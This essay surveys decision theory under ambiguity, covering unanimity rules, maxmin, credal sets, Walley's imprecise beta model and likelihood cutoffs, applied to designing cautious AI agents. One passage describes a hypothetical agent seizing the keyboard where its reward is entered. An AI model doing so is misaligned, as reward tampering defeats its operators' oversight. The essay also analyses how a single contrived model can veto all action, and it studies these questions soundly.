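# Choosing the Set of Plausible Models for an Agent That Acts Only on Unanimous Agreement

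## Acting only when every model agrees, and how one model can block everything

An agent seldom knows what each of its possible actions will lead to. The standard approach in decision theory, the study of rational choice, is to assign one probability to each possible outcome and take the action that does best on average. A more cautious agent holds several rival sets of probabilities when the evidence does not single one out, and leaves its current course only if the change looks at least as good under all of them. Economists worked out this theory in the 1980s. Researchers on AI safety have since taken up close relatives of it, because an AI system that could do serious damage should need a strong case before it does anything risky. But the agent's behavior depends on which sets of probabilities it consults, and a single badly chosen one can keep it from acting at all.

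### Models, the default and the gain

A *model* is a hypothesis that gives probabilities for what follows from each action. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, open their survey with an example. John is 70, smokes, has high cholesterol and wants to know his chance of developing heart disease in the next ten years. Five online calculators give him 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%. They give his partner Lisa 11%, 21%, 11%, 27% and 27%. Each calculator is a model, and John has no basis for choosing among them.

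Getting from here to a decision takes three more terms. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is, and the *expected utility* (EU) of an action under a model is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by that model's probabilities. The models differ only in their probabilities; the utilities stay the same throughout. The *default*, or status quo, is what happens if the agent does not act. The *gain* of an action *a* under a model *m* is then

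gain(*a*, *m*) = EU(*a*, *m*) − EU(default, *m*).

For John, the default is to buy no extra insurance. Suppose one policy is worth buying only if his risk is above 40%. Its gain is positive under two of his calculators and negative under three. A cheaper policy, worth buying at any risk above 20%, has a positive gain under all five. For Lisa, the results are split three to two even for the cheaper policy.

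An agent's *plausible set* is the set of models it consults before acting. Under the *unanimity rule*, the agent acts only if the gain is at least zero under every model in that set. John buys the cheap policy but not the expensive one, and Lisa buys nothing.

The default can be something other than inaction. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes that an AI system unsure whether its plan is permissible should choose an option that clearly is, which may mean doing nothing where that is safe, or else ask a human. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give their agent a mentor, a person or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose in its place. The choice of default matters because the gain compares an action only with it, so the rule offers no protection if the default is dangerous.

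### Bewley's theory

The Yale economist Truman Bewley set out the theory behind the rule in *Knightian Decision Theory* (circulated in 1986, published in 2002). The title refers to Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where one can know or calculate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where one cannot. Bewley removed one assumption from the standard theory and added another.

He dropped *completeness*, the assumption that for any two options the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. In 1962, Robert Aumann had already called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, in a passage that Karni and Vierø quote in *Comparative Incompleteness* (2020). An agent without completeness may have no ranking of two options, which differs from being indifferent between them. Someone indifferent between two policies would switch for a one-penny discount, but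 John would not, because his calculators disagree about the expensive policy.

A set of probability distributions takes the place of the single one. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, proved a clean version of the result. Suppose an agent's preferences are transitive, rank any two lotteries with known odds, favour an option that does at least as well in every possible state of the world, and have no sudden jumps. Suppose also that they satisfy *independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. Then, leaving aside an agent that is indifferent to everything, there is exactly one closed convex set *C* of probability distributions such that

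*f* is at least as good as *g* if and only if EU(*f*, *p*) ≥ EU(*g*, *p*) for every *p* in *C*.

Conversely, any such set yields preferences with those properties. Unanimity is therefore less arbitrary than it may look, because anyone who accepts these conditions without assuming completeness is already using it. Replacing *g* with the default gives the unanimity rule, which is equivalent to a worst-case test that the smallest gain over the set is at least zero.

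Bewley instead defined strict preference as strictly higher expected utility under every distribution. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that this is not in general equivalent to the weak version above. For an agent with a default, an action whose gain is exactly zero under some model can pass the weak test but fails the strict one.

An incomplete ranking does not determine what the agent should do when it cannot rank two options. Bewley therefore added an assumption called *inertia*, under which the agent keeps to a status quo unless it prefers an alternative. (Belief inertia, a later term, is a different problem, in which evidence fails to narrow a very wide set of models.) Gilboa and Marinacci find the assumption reasonable as a description, especially of organisations, but report that many consider it less than rational. This objection seems weaker when designers chose the status quo because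 it was safe.

Rigotti and Shannon (2005) note in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* that when the set contains a single distribution, preferences are complete and the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility. An agent that requires unanimity can therefore be anything from a standard maximiser to one that never acts, depending on the set.

### How maxmin differs

*Maxmin*, a better-known rule that also uses a set of distributions, scores each option by its lowest expected utility over the set and picks the option with the highest score. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the axioms for it in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Because every option gets a score, maxmin ranks every pair and so satisfies completeness. However, it violates the sure-thing principle, as Hill explains in *Decision under Uncertainty* (2018). Under this principle, a preference between two options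 should not depend on what they yield in cases where they yield the same. Unanimity satisfies the sure-thing principle but not completeness.

Maxmin and unanimity can lead to different decisions. Suppose the default is worth 10 under one model and 0 under another, while some action is worth 4 under both. An agent using maxmin compares the worst cases, 4 against 0, and acts. An agent requiring unanimity keeps the default, because acting has a gain of −6 under the first model. The decisions differ because maxmin uses the worst case of each option separately, possibly from different models, whereas unanimity compares the two options within each model.

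Disagreement runs only one way. If an action is at least as good as the default under every model, its worst case is at least as good as the default's worst case, so maxmin ranks it at least as high. Gilboa and colleagues turn this into an axiom, Consistency, and add another, Caution: when the unanimity ranking does not favour an uncertain option over one with known odds, take the one with known odds. Together with the other axioms, these produce maxmin over the same set. One can read maxmin as unanimity plus a procedure for the cases that unanimity leaves open. (A variant called alpha-maxmin softens that procedure by blending the worst case with the best.)

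Maxmin and unanimity coincide in the common case where the default has the same expected utility under every model. An action's worst-case score is then at least the default's score exactly when the action's gain is at least zero under every model. In this case, objections to maxmin also apply to unanimity.

Hill reports one such objection. An urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions, and the agent treats every composition as possible. Maxmin ranks a bet on black from this urn below a bet on black from an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones. Unanimity leaves the two bets unranked, so an agent whose default is the 1-in-100 bet will keep it, though few people would. The agent doesn't switch because the set includes a few extreme distributions in which the unknown urn contains almost no black balls.

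### Two facts about the plausible set

*Enlarging the plausible set can only shrink the list of permitted actions.* Let *P* be a plausible set and *Q* a larger one that contains it. Any action with a gain of at least zero under every model in *Q* also has a gain of at least zero under every model in *P*, so *P* permits every action that *Q* permits, and perhaps others. Removing models can therefore only add permitted actions.

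Similarly, Karni and Vierø find in a simple portfolio problem that an investor with more incomplete preferences shows more inertia when prices change. Hill shows the counterpart for maxmin, that when two agents have the same utilities and one's set contains the other's, the agent with the larger set is more averse to uncertainty.

*Unanimity over a set is the same as unanimity over its convex hull.* The *convex hull* of a set of models is the set together with every mixture of its members, where a mixture puts weights on some models (none negative, adding up to 1) and averages their probabilities. Expected utility is an average, so the gain under a mixture is the same weighted average of the gains under its ingredients:

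gain(*a*, mixture) = *w*₁·gain(*a*, *m*₁) + … + *w*ₖ·gain(*a*, *m*ₖ).

If every gain on the right is at least zero, so is the sum, so an action that passes the test on the original set also passes it on the hull. Conversely, the hull contains the original set, so by the first fact an action that passes on the hull also passes on the original set.

This is why theorists can represent belief with *credal sets*, which are closed convex sets of probability distributions, without changing any decision. It also means that only the extreme models, those that are not mixtures of others, affect what the agent does. Adding mixtures of them to the set blocks no further actions.

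Gilboa and colleagues state a sharper version, taken from earlier work by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci. Every comparison that holds unanimously in one set of models also holds unanimously in a second set exactly when the second set's closed convex hull lies inside the first's. Adding a model outside the existing hull must therefore break some comparison that held before. Some conceivable action is then no longer permitted, though it may not be one of the actions actually available.

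### The reservoir and the tenth model

A controller runs a reservoir and considers releasing water tonight. The default is to keep the gates shut. Nine models in its plausible set predict a modest gain of +1 from the release. A tenth model fits all the past data just as well but predicts that this release will burst a dam downstream, for a gain of −1000.

The smallest gain is −1000, so the unanimity rule blocks the release. An agent that averages would first put a weight *w* on the tenth model and share the rest among the other nine. Its expected gain is

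(1 − *w*)·1 + *w*·(−1000) = 1 − 1001*w*,

which is at least zero when *w* is at most 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Averaging is not reckless here. With equal weights on all ten models the expected gain is −99.1, and the averaging controller keeps the gates shut too.

What separates the rules is how they respond to the size of the loss and the weight of the model. The same calculation for smaller losses gives:

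| Gain under the tenth model | Averaging permits the release if the tenth model's weight is at most | Unanimity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1000 | 0.1% | blocks |
| −1 | 50% | blocks |
| −0.01 | 99% | blocks |

Under unanimity, a trivial loss in one model blocks the action just as a burst dam would, whatever the model's weight. Blending the tenth model with the others doesn't help. If the tenth model stays in the set, adding blends doesn't change the decision, by the convex-hull fact. If a half-and-half blend with one of the nine replaces it, the blend gives a gain of −499.5, which still blocks the action. The blend passes only once the tenth model's share in it falls to 1/1001, and at that point the designer is in effect averaging the models.

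### The veto as safeguard and as obstacle

A *single-model veto* occurs when an action is blocked because its gain is negative under one model, however well it does under the rest. The rule is meant to provide this veto. If the true environment is one of the models in the plausible set, every action the rule permits has a true expected utility at least as high as the default's, because the test covered the true model. A majority of mistaken models cannot override the true model's veto. By contrast, an averaging controller that gives the tenth model a weight of 1 in 2,000 releases the water, and the dam bursts if that model is the true one.

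Cohen and Hutter describe a case in which this kind of veto would be desirable. Their agent uses maxmin over its most probable models. Suppose a human operator types in its reward at a keyboard. Under one model, reward is whatever number someone enters there, so seizing the keyboard yields very high reward. Under another, reward is how satisfied the operators are, so seizing the keyboard yields low reward. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to seize it to find out which model is right. The pessimistic agent judges the seizure by its worst case, which is at most the low value under the satisfaction model, so it presumably leaves the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter offer this example only as informal motivation.

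A model that deserves no attention can block an action just as effectively. A *contrived model* matches all the data so far but also predicts, without support, that some action will cause disaster. The reservoir's tenth model may be contrived, or it may reflect a real crack in the dam that no past release was large enough to expose. The gain is −1000 either way. Past data cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because the tenth model fits those data as well as the others do. The most direct test is the release that the veto forbids.

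Contrived models are also easy to construct. Anyone can take a model that fits the data and add "and if the controller opens gate 3 tonight, the dam bursts". One such model for each non-default action, or a single model that predicts disaster after any departure from the default, is enough to block everything but the default. The forum post *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* raises this worry about an AI that applies maxmin to its uncertainty: some hypotheses might always make every action except the null action look bad, so the AI would always pick the null action.

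Experiments show milder drawbacks. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports simulations of a guardrail that filters actions by the highest probability of harm under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. That probability tended to exceed the action's true probability of harm. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 finding that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. The veto can therefore cause problems even without exotic hypotheses, though how serious they are must depend on the task.

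### Which models enter, and how much agreement to require

A designer who wants the reservoir controller to release water under the nine models, without giving up all protection, can change either the plausible set or the unanimity rule. Changing the set means finding a reason to exclude the tenth model. Evidence alone probably won't settle which models belong in the set. Gilboa and colleagues remark that even what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, and compare deciding this to choosing a significance level in a statistical test.

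The other is the amount of agreement required. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) contrasts Bewley's for-all rule with a for-some rule, which counts one option as at least as good as another if that holds under at least one model. The for-some rule ranks every pair but can violate transitivity. It also looks hopeless as a safety rule, because it would permit the release even if nine models gave −1000 and one gave +1.

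They also study intermediate rules, which sort the models into groups that may overlap and permit an action if at least one group is unanimous. If the groups are all the possible sets of nine of the ten reservoir models, this becomes a supermajority rule that permits an action if at least nine models give a gain of zero or more.

Excluding the tenth model and requiring nine out of ten both permit tonight's release, but they are different policies. Suppose tomorrow a different release has a negative gain under the third model only. The controller that excluded the tenth model still blocks it, because the third model remains in its set, while the nine-out-of-ten controller permits it. In general, the nine-out-of-ten rule permits everything that excluding any one fixed model would permit, and usually more. A controller that excludes the tenth model can take an action with a negative gain if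 the tenth model is true, whereas a nine-out-of-ten controller can do so whichever model is true, provided the true model is the only one that assigns the action a negative gain.

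## Admitting every model the evidence allows

One option is to include in the plausible set every model that the evidence leaves open. The designer then never has to defend excluding a model as too far-fetched, and a model that correctly predicts a disaster stays in the set until the evidence refutes it. But an agent with this set learns almost nothing from experience, so it hardly ever acts under the unanimity rule.

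### The case for leaving nothing out

The philosopher James Joyce is the best-known defender of this approach. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, explains Joyce's reasoning with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first holds fifty black and fifty white marbles, so the probability of drawing black is 0.5. The second holds black and white marbles in unknown proportions. The third could hold marbles of any colour. Someone might assign 0.5 to the second urn by symmetry, but the same reasoning gives two answers for the third: 1/2 if the options are "black" and "not black", and 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour words of English.

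*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) discusses a similar puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. Treating all side lengths as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube's side is at most 1 metre. Treating all face areas, from 0 to 4 square metres, as equally likely gives the same event a probability of 1/4.

Joyce concludes that giving a single number is a mistake, because the agent doesn't know enough to justify any one number. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, reach a similar view about choices such as whether to add a vaccine with unknown risks to the standard package for newborns. They think it is irrational to act on an arbitrarily chosen probability, and describe two usual alternatives, which are to keep to a default or to plan for the worst case.

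The argument also applies to sets. Suppose a designer admits every probability from 0.1 to 0.9 for the second urn. The evidence gives no reason to stop at 0.1 rather than 0.09. Joyce therefore includes all the probability functions compatible with the evidence, and only those. The resulting range can still be narrow. For example, an urn might hold biased coins in mirror-image pairs, such as one with a 30% chance of heads and one with a 70% chance. Every compatible function then gives a probability of exactly 0.5 that a coin drawn at random lands heads on its first toss.

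### Why the range never narrows

Suppose a coin's bias is unknown. No evidence yet rules out any bias, so the probability of heads on the first toss ranges from 0 to 1. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the coin looks very close to fair, but the range for the next toss is still 0 to 1, and it would be even after a billion tosses. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

The reason is easiest to see with a standard family of priors (probabilities held before the data), the beta distributions. Two numbers describe each one: *t*, the initial probability of heads, and *s*, the prior's strength. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

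(*s*·*t* + *h*) / (*s* + *n*).

The prior works like *s* imaginary earlier tosses, a fraction *t* of which landed heads. With *t* = 0.1 and *s* = 10, the 1,000 real tosses raise the probability of heads from 0.1 to 0.496. With *s* = 1,000,000, they raise it only to 0.1004. Given enough tosses, the estimate from each prior would approach the true probability, but the set always contains a prior with a larger *s* whose estimate has barely changed.

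The full set also contains priors that update in the wrong direction, since the probability axioms allow them. Bradley describes one that gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss but, after a head, gives tails a probability near 1 on the next.

When the set contains every probability function, the unanimity rule permits an action only if it does at least as well as the default in every outcome that the evidence has not ruled out, regardless of how likely each outcome is. Suppose an action gains 1 if a coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails. Even after a million heads in a row, some model in the set gives heads a probability near 0 on the next flip, so the rule blocks the action.

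Vallinder proves that excluding the extremes does not restore learning. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues against ranges that run from 0 to 1, and Joyce mentions a similar restriction without endorsing it. Suppose we admit every prior that initially gives heads a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and gives some weight to every interval of possible biases. After any sequence of tosses, each number between 0.1 and 0.9 is still the probability of heads under some admitted prior. The range starts out narrower but never shrinks below its initial width.

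For learning to return, the total number of imaginary tosses needs a limit. Vallinder mistakenly suggests in passing that it is enough to keep the imaginary heads and imaginary tails within a fixed ratio of each other. A ratio of at most 3 to 1 keeps the initial probability between 0.25 and 0.75, but a prior with 250,000 imaginary heads and 750,000 imaginary tails still gives about 0.25 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses.

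### From one coin to nearly everything

Joyce accepts inertia in the coin case, reasoning that someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no settled opinion about how tosses should change their mind. That seems defensible for one strange coin. Vallinder calls this *local* inertia and argues that Joyce's principle leads to *global* inertia, which covers almost every belief.

The argument starts before the agent has any evidence, when the principle admits every probability function compatible with having none. Some constraints remain, such as the rule that an agent who learns that an event has a 30% chance should give it a probability of 0.3. But this rule applies only once the agent has learned the chance, so it doesn't limit the starting probability of any claim that could be true or false. Each such claim therefore starts with a range from 0 to 1.

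Vallinder then considers how an agent might narrow the range. It could infer a coin's chance of heads from its symmetrical shape, but only if it knew that other factors, such as the time of day, make no difference. That knowledge comes from physical theory, and the agent's probability for the theory also ranges from 0 to 1. It could defer to an expert, but would first need evidence that the person is an expert. A claim therefore keeps its full range unless the evidence logically entails it or its negation. The reservoir controller could never become more confident that a release is safe, no matter how many safe releases it had on record.

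One reply is that the problem comes from requiring belief to go no further than the evidence, since even someone with a single prior needs a reason to reject absurdly strong priors. Vallinder partly agrees but sees two differences. Someone with a single prior is allowed to adopt a very strong one, whereas Joyce's principle requires the agent to include all of them in its set. Any single beta prior also converges to the truth eventually, but the whole set never does.

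Another reply is that some starting sets are rational and others are not, even if nobody can say exactly which. Vallinder answers that defenders of this view should at least show that none of the sets they count as rational leads to widespread inertia. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, which is sympathetic to Joyce's aims, proposes replacing this framework with the philosopher Henry Kyburg's, in which probability is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis. The paper also argues that trimming a small amount from each end of the range would not satisfy someone who strictly follows the evidence, since the evidence doesn't determine how much to trim.

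Vallinder's own suggestions are more modest. One is to require every member of the set to be compatible with the evidence, but not require the set to include every compatible function. Designers would then have some freedom over how wide to make the set. Another is to give the members weights that change as evidence comes in. A third idea is to discard functions that gave the observed data too low a probability, but Vallinder thinks this could leave the set empty or make it depend on the order in which the evidence arrived.

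### Walley's limit on prior strength

The statistician Peter Walley had a remedy for the coin case by 1991. His *imprecise beta model* admits every initial probability *t* between 0 and 1 but fixes the strength *s*. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, a lecture on the version for more than two outcomes, gives the resulting bounds. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss lies between

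*h* / (*n* + *s*) and (*h* + *s*) / (*n* + *s*).

With *s* = 2 and 7 heads in 10 tosses, the lower bound is 7/12, or about 0.58, as if two further tosses had both landed tails. The upper bound is 9/12, or 0.75, as if both had landed heads. Before any tosses, the range is the full 0 to 1, so the agent starts out completely ignorant about the next toss, as Joyce wants. After *n* tosses, the width of the range is *s*/(*n* + *s*), which falls to a half after *s* tosses and keeps shrinking towards zero.

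Bradley uses this model to show that inertia is avoidable. Removing priors with extreme starting points is neither necessary nor sufficient to restore learning, because inertia comes from allowing priors of unlimited strength. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, instead proposes constraining the set as a whole. Bradley responds that for beta priors, a cap on strength is enough to prevent inertia, and one can check it for each prior separately.

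The model also handles the puzzle about categories, because its answer for red marbles is the same whether the other marbles count as one category or ten. Bradley points out that no single prior can meet all such symmetry requirements.

### Choosing *s* is choosing the size of the set

A larger *s* lowers the lower bound and raises the upper one, which has the same effect as adding models. The table shows the effect on two decisions. The first is an even-money bet on heads after 7 heads in 10 tosses. The second is the reservoir release, with the same gains as before (+1 or −1000), when every past release has been harmless. The rule permits the release once the chance of a burst is 1/1001 or less under every model, which takes 1,000 × *s* harmless releases.

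| *s* | Range for heads after 7 in 10 | Even-money bet on heads | Harmless releases needed before another is permitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.64 to 0.73 | permitted | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.75 | permitted | 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.35 to 0.85 | blocked | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.06 to 0.97 | blocked | 100,000 |
| no limit | 0 to 1 | blocked | no number is enough |

The bet is permitted up to *s* = 4 and blocked above it. The designer cannot use the ten tosses to decide which side of 4 to choose, because *s* determines how much weight those tosses get. Records of other coins might help, but only if the designer has already decided that other coins are relevant.

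Bernard suggests setting *s* to 1 or 2. With *s* = 1, the bounds match the classical confidence limits for the next observation, and Bernard wants the range wide enough to include the answers from the usual "uninformative" priors. These reasons are reasonable, but they rest on agreement with other methods rather than on anything about the coin. Bradley instead treats the cap as expressing how much risk of error an agent will accept. For instance, a designer who wants the lower bound to be at least one half after ten heads in ten tosses needs an *s* of 10 or less.

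The charge of arbitrariness is partly right because, as Vallinder concedes, any set that permits learning has a boundary that the evidence does not determine. How much this matters depends on the amount of data and on the stakes. For any fixed *s*, enough tosses make the choice unimportant. With rare disasters, the choice between *s* = 1 and *s* = 10 can mean thousands of extra trials, and if the rule forbids the agent to act, someone else would have to supply the data.

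### The same problem in the debate on cluelessness

Moral philosophers meet this difficulty when they ask which charities do the most good. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) discusses cases where there are reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Saving lives, for example, also changes the size of future populations. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) argues that, in such cases, reasonable probability functions may give different answers about whether donating to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good than donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. A unanimity rule then ranks neither charity above the other. Mogensen's donor may choose either, but an agent bound to a default would keep the money.

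One reply is that effects nobody has thought of should count equally in both directions, like the mirror-image coins, and so cancel out. Opponents point to specific reasons to suspect a bias one way or the other, which leaves open how far those reasons should widen the range. Critics in online exchanges have also renewed the charge of arbitrariness, asking how much justification a probability function needs to belong in the set. Defenders of wide sets answer that nobody, including people who use a single prior, has a complete standard for setting probabilities. That seems fair, but it doesn't help a designer decide how wide to make the set.

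### What the set must exclude before any data arrive

The coin case shows that a usable set needs a limit on prior strength. Real sensors make mistakes, so the set also needs a second limit. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) extends Walley's model to the case where any outcome has some chance of being recorded as any other. The range of probabilities for the next outcome then stays at 0 to 1, no matter what the data are or how small the chance of error is.

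In one example, the records show 12 outcomes of one type and 23 of another, with a 20% error rate and *s* = 2. Nearly all the priors give the first type a probability of about 0.34. But as *t* rises above 0.99999 towards 1, the probability climbs to 1. These priors start out almost certain of the first type, so under them all 23 contrary records count as mistakes. Here the designer must exclude the extreme priors by keeping *t* away from 0 and 1, as well as limiting *s*.

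The set must also exclude models in which past outcomes provide no evidence about future ones, or provide misleading evidence. Walley's model does this by assuming that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, so the next toss is treated as part of the same series. In the reservoir example, this assumption removes the tenth model, because that model predicts that tonight's release will differ from all the earlier ones. It removes the model whether the prediction is contrived or the dam has a real crack. A designer worried about cracks would have to add models of them back, such as models in which the chance of a burst rises with the size of the release, and would need to limit the strength of those models too.

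## Drawing the boundary by fit to the data and by what is at stake

Walley's limit on prior strength takes effect before any data arrive. A designer could instead start with a wide set of models and remove the ones that predict the data badly. Economists have studied several such rules, which let an agent learn but cannot remove the reservoir's tenth model, because it has predicted everything so far as well as the other nine. Under another proposal, the agent keeps doubtful models in the set but consults them only when a lot is at stake.

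### Keeping the models that predicted well

The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it assigns to the data the agent has observed. If a coin lands heads with probability θ (its *bias*), the likelihood of θ given one particular sequence with 7 heads in 10 tosses is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. This is highest at θ = 0.7, but even there it is only about 0.002, since any exact sequence of ten tosses is improbable. Models are therefore compared by *relative likelihood*, which is a model's likelihood divided by the highest likelihood in the set. A *likelihood cutoff* keeps only the models whose relative likelihood is at least a chosen number between 0 and 1.

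After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a fair coin has a relative likelihood of 0.44, and a coin with a 0.3 probability of heads has a relative likelihood of 0.03. A cutoff of 0.15 keeps the fair coin and drops the other. It keeps every probability of heads from roughly 0.40 to 0.91. The table shows how this range changes with the cutoff and with more data.

| Cutoff | 7 heads in 10 | 70 in 100 | 700 in 1,000 |
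| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.24 to 0.97 | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| 0.15 | 0.40 to 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.78 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 to 0.85 | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.70 only | 0.70 only | 0.70 only |

Ten times as many tosses cut the width to about a third. Stubborn priors no longer prevent learning, because they predict badly and drop out of the set. For example, after these ten tosses, a prior centered on 0.1 with the strength of a million imaginary tosses has a likelihood about 30,000 times lower than that of the best-fitting bias.

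An agent that requires unanimity will take an even-money bet on heads only if every remaining bias is at least 0.5. To meet this condition, the cutoff must be above 0.44 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, but only above 0.0003 after 70 in 100. As with Walley's *s*, the choice of cutoff matters mainly when data are scarce.

The reservoir gives similar results if every release carries the same chance of a burst. A cutoff of 0.15 permits another release after about 1,900 harmless ones, close to the 2,000 that Walley's model requires with *s* = 2. A cutoff of 0.01 requires about 4,600.

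### How strict to be, and when to test

In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) traces this family of ideas to Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who in 1982 scored each probability distribution for "epistemic reliability". Their agent considers only the distributions that score above a threshold and plans for the worst case among them. Reliability is broader than likelihood because it can reflect the quality of the information behind a distribution. Gärdenfors and Sahlin gave no formal account of how the threshold should depend on the decision.

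The strictest likelihood rule, *maximum-likelihood updating*, keeps only the models that gave the observed data the highest probability, a cutoff of 1. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defined the rule for sets of priors and derived it from axioms. It can make a cautious agent bold. After 7 heads in 10, the agent is left with a bias of 0.70 and would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads. An agent that started by weighting every bias equally would pay at most 67 cents. *Ambiguity aversion under maximum likelihood updating* constructs a case in which an agent using maxmin at first prefers an urn with known odds to an ambiguous one, then switches to the ambiguous urn after symmetric draws from both.

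Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, allow any cutoff above 0. They note that, with plenty of data, a cutoff *c* keeps the parameter values that a standard likelihood-ratio test with critical value −2 log *c* doesn't reject. For *c* = 0.15 the critical value is 3.79, close to the usual 5% value of 3.84, so this cutoff excludes the true bias about one time in twenty. The error can be larger in small samples. With ten tosses, a cutoff of 0.15 rejects a fair coin if there are at most 2 heads or at least 8, which happens 11% of the time.

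The unanimity rule's safety guarantee depends on the true model being in the plausible set. A cutoff weakens this guarantee because the true model can start in the set and drop out through bad luck.

Epstein and Schneider reduce the damage by retesting the original set after every new observation. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 8 times in the first 10 tosses and 5 times in the next 10. The fair-coin model's relative likelihood is 0.146 after the first ten, just below the cutoff, but 0.40 after all twenty, so the model returns to the set. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, studies a rule that applies the cutoff only to the surviving models. Removal is permanent under that rule, so the order in which news arrives can change what the agent finally believes. Only a cutoff low enough to remove nothing is sure to avoid this. For a safety rule, retesting the original set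 seems clearly better.

Epstein and Schneider also let an agent treat part of its environment as unlearnable. In one of their examples, each draw comes from a new urn with five balls. One ball has the same colour in every urn, and a different administrator chooses the other four each time, including at least one black and one white. The agent can learn the colour of the fixed ball. But if that ball is black, the chance of drawing black next still ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 after the agent has learned this, and more draws will not narrow the range. If a designer classed the condition of the dam as unlearnable in this way, the corresponding veto would be permanent.

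### Models that survive inside mixtures

In Kovach's *partial Bayesian updating*, the cutoff can depend on the information received. A cutoff of 0 keeps every model, and a cutoff of 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating. The initial set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members, and the test applies to those too.

One of Kovach's examples has an urn with three estimates of its contents: 45% red, 45% blue and 10% yellow; 60%, 20% and 20%; and 10%, 30% and 60%. The agent then learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. The estimates had given this a probability of 90%, 80% and 40%, so the third has a relative likelihood of 0.44 and fails a cutoff of 0.5. The two remaining estimates now put the chance of red at 50% and 75%. But a mixture of nine parts of the third estimate to one part of the first just passes the cutoff, and it puts the chance of red at only 30%. The agent would accept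 an even-money bet on red if it tested the three estimates alone, but it rejects the bet under Kovach's set, which includes the mixture.

By the convex-hull fact from earlier, adding mixtures to a finished set changes no decision, but adding them before the test can. Suppose a model that predicts a burst dam fits the data ten times worse than the best of the others. It fails a cutoff of 0.15 on its own, but a mixture that gives it 94% of the weight passes, and after updating it still has 63% of the weight. Because the model predicts a gain of −1000, that is far more than enough to block the release. When mixtures are tested too, the predicted burst stops affecting the decision only if the model fits about 5,700 times worse than the best, compared with about 7 times worse when models are tested alone. A designer who wants the cutoff to work as intended should test the models before mixing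 them.

### Why no cutoff removes a contrived model

Let *m* be a good model of the reservoir. Let *m*′ make the same predictions as *m* except that, if the controller opens gate 3 tonight, the dam bursts. Nobody has opened gate 3 on such a night before. Suppose the controller has taken actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ and observed outcomes *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. The likelihood of *m* is the product

*m*(*x*₁ | *a*₁) × *m*(*x*₂ | *a*₂, history) × … × *m*(*x*ₙ | *a*ₙ, history).

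The two models agree on all these past steps, so their likelihoods are equal, factor by factor. Any rule based on likelihood alone must therefore keep both or drop both. If it keeps both, *m*′ blocks gate 3.

The result holds for any cutoff, fixed or changing over time. It also covers maximum-likelihood updating, because a contrived copy of the best model has the same likelihood and is therefore kept too. Kovach makes the key step an axiom, which requires an agent that keeps one model to keep any other that gave the observed event at least as high a probability.

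More data of the same kind won't distinguish the models. An engineer's inspection could do so if *m*′ predicted visible cracks, but a more carefully contrived model would predict a clean inspection followed by a burst.

Some contrived models fit the data better than sensible ones. A model that predicts the exact sequence of ten tosses with certainty has a likelihood of 1, against 0.002 for a bias of 0.7. If such a model is in the set, a cutoff of 0.15 removes every fixed bias and keeps the contrived model. The coin example avoided this only because every model in its initial set was a fixed bias. So a likelihood cutoff can't replace the earlier decision about which models to admit, and if the set is rich enough to include such contrived models, the cutoff makes things worse by removing the sensible ones.

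The tie's one benefit is that it also protects a correct warning about an untested action. Breaking the tie requires information from outside the likelihood, such as a lower prior probability for *m*′, and a cutoff on posterior weight would use that information.

### Consulting more models when more is at stake

Hill replaces the single plausible set with a family of nested sets, called a *confidence ranking*. The smallest contains the models the agent trusts most, and each larger set adds less trusted ones. Hill compares them to a committee that starts with the leading scientists, then adds all the professors, then every active researcher. The agent has more confidence in a claim that holds for every model in a larger set.

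A second component, the *cautiousness coefficient*, assigns a set of models to each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. In the unanimity version, every model in the set must agree. Bewley's theory is the special case of this version in which every decision gets the same set.

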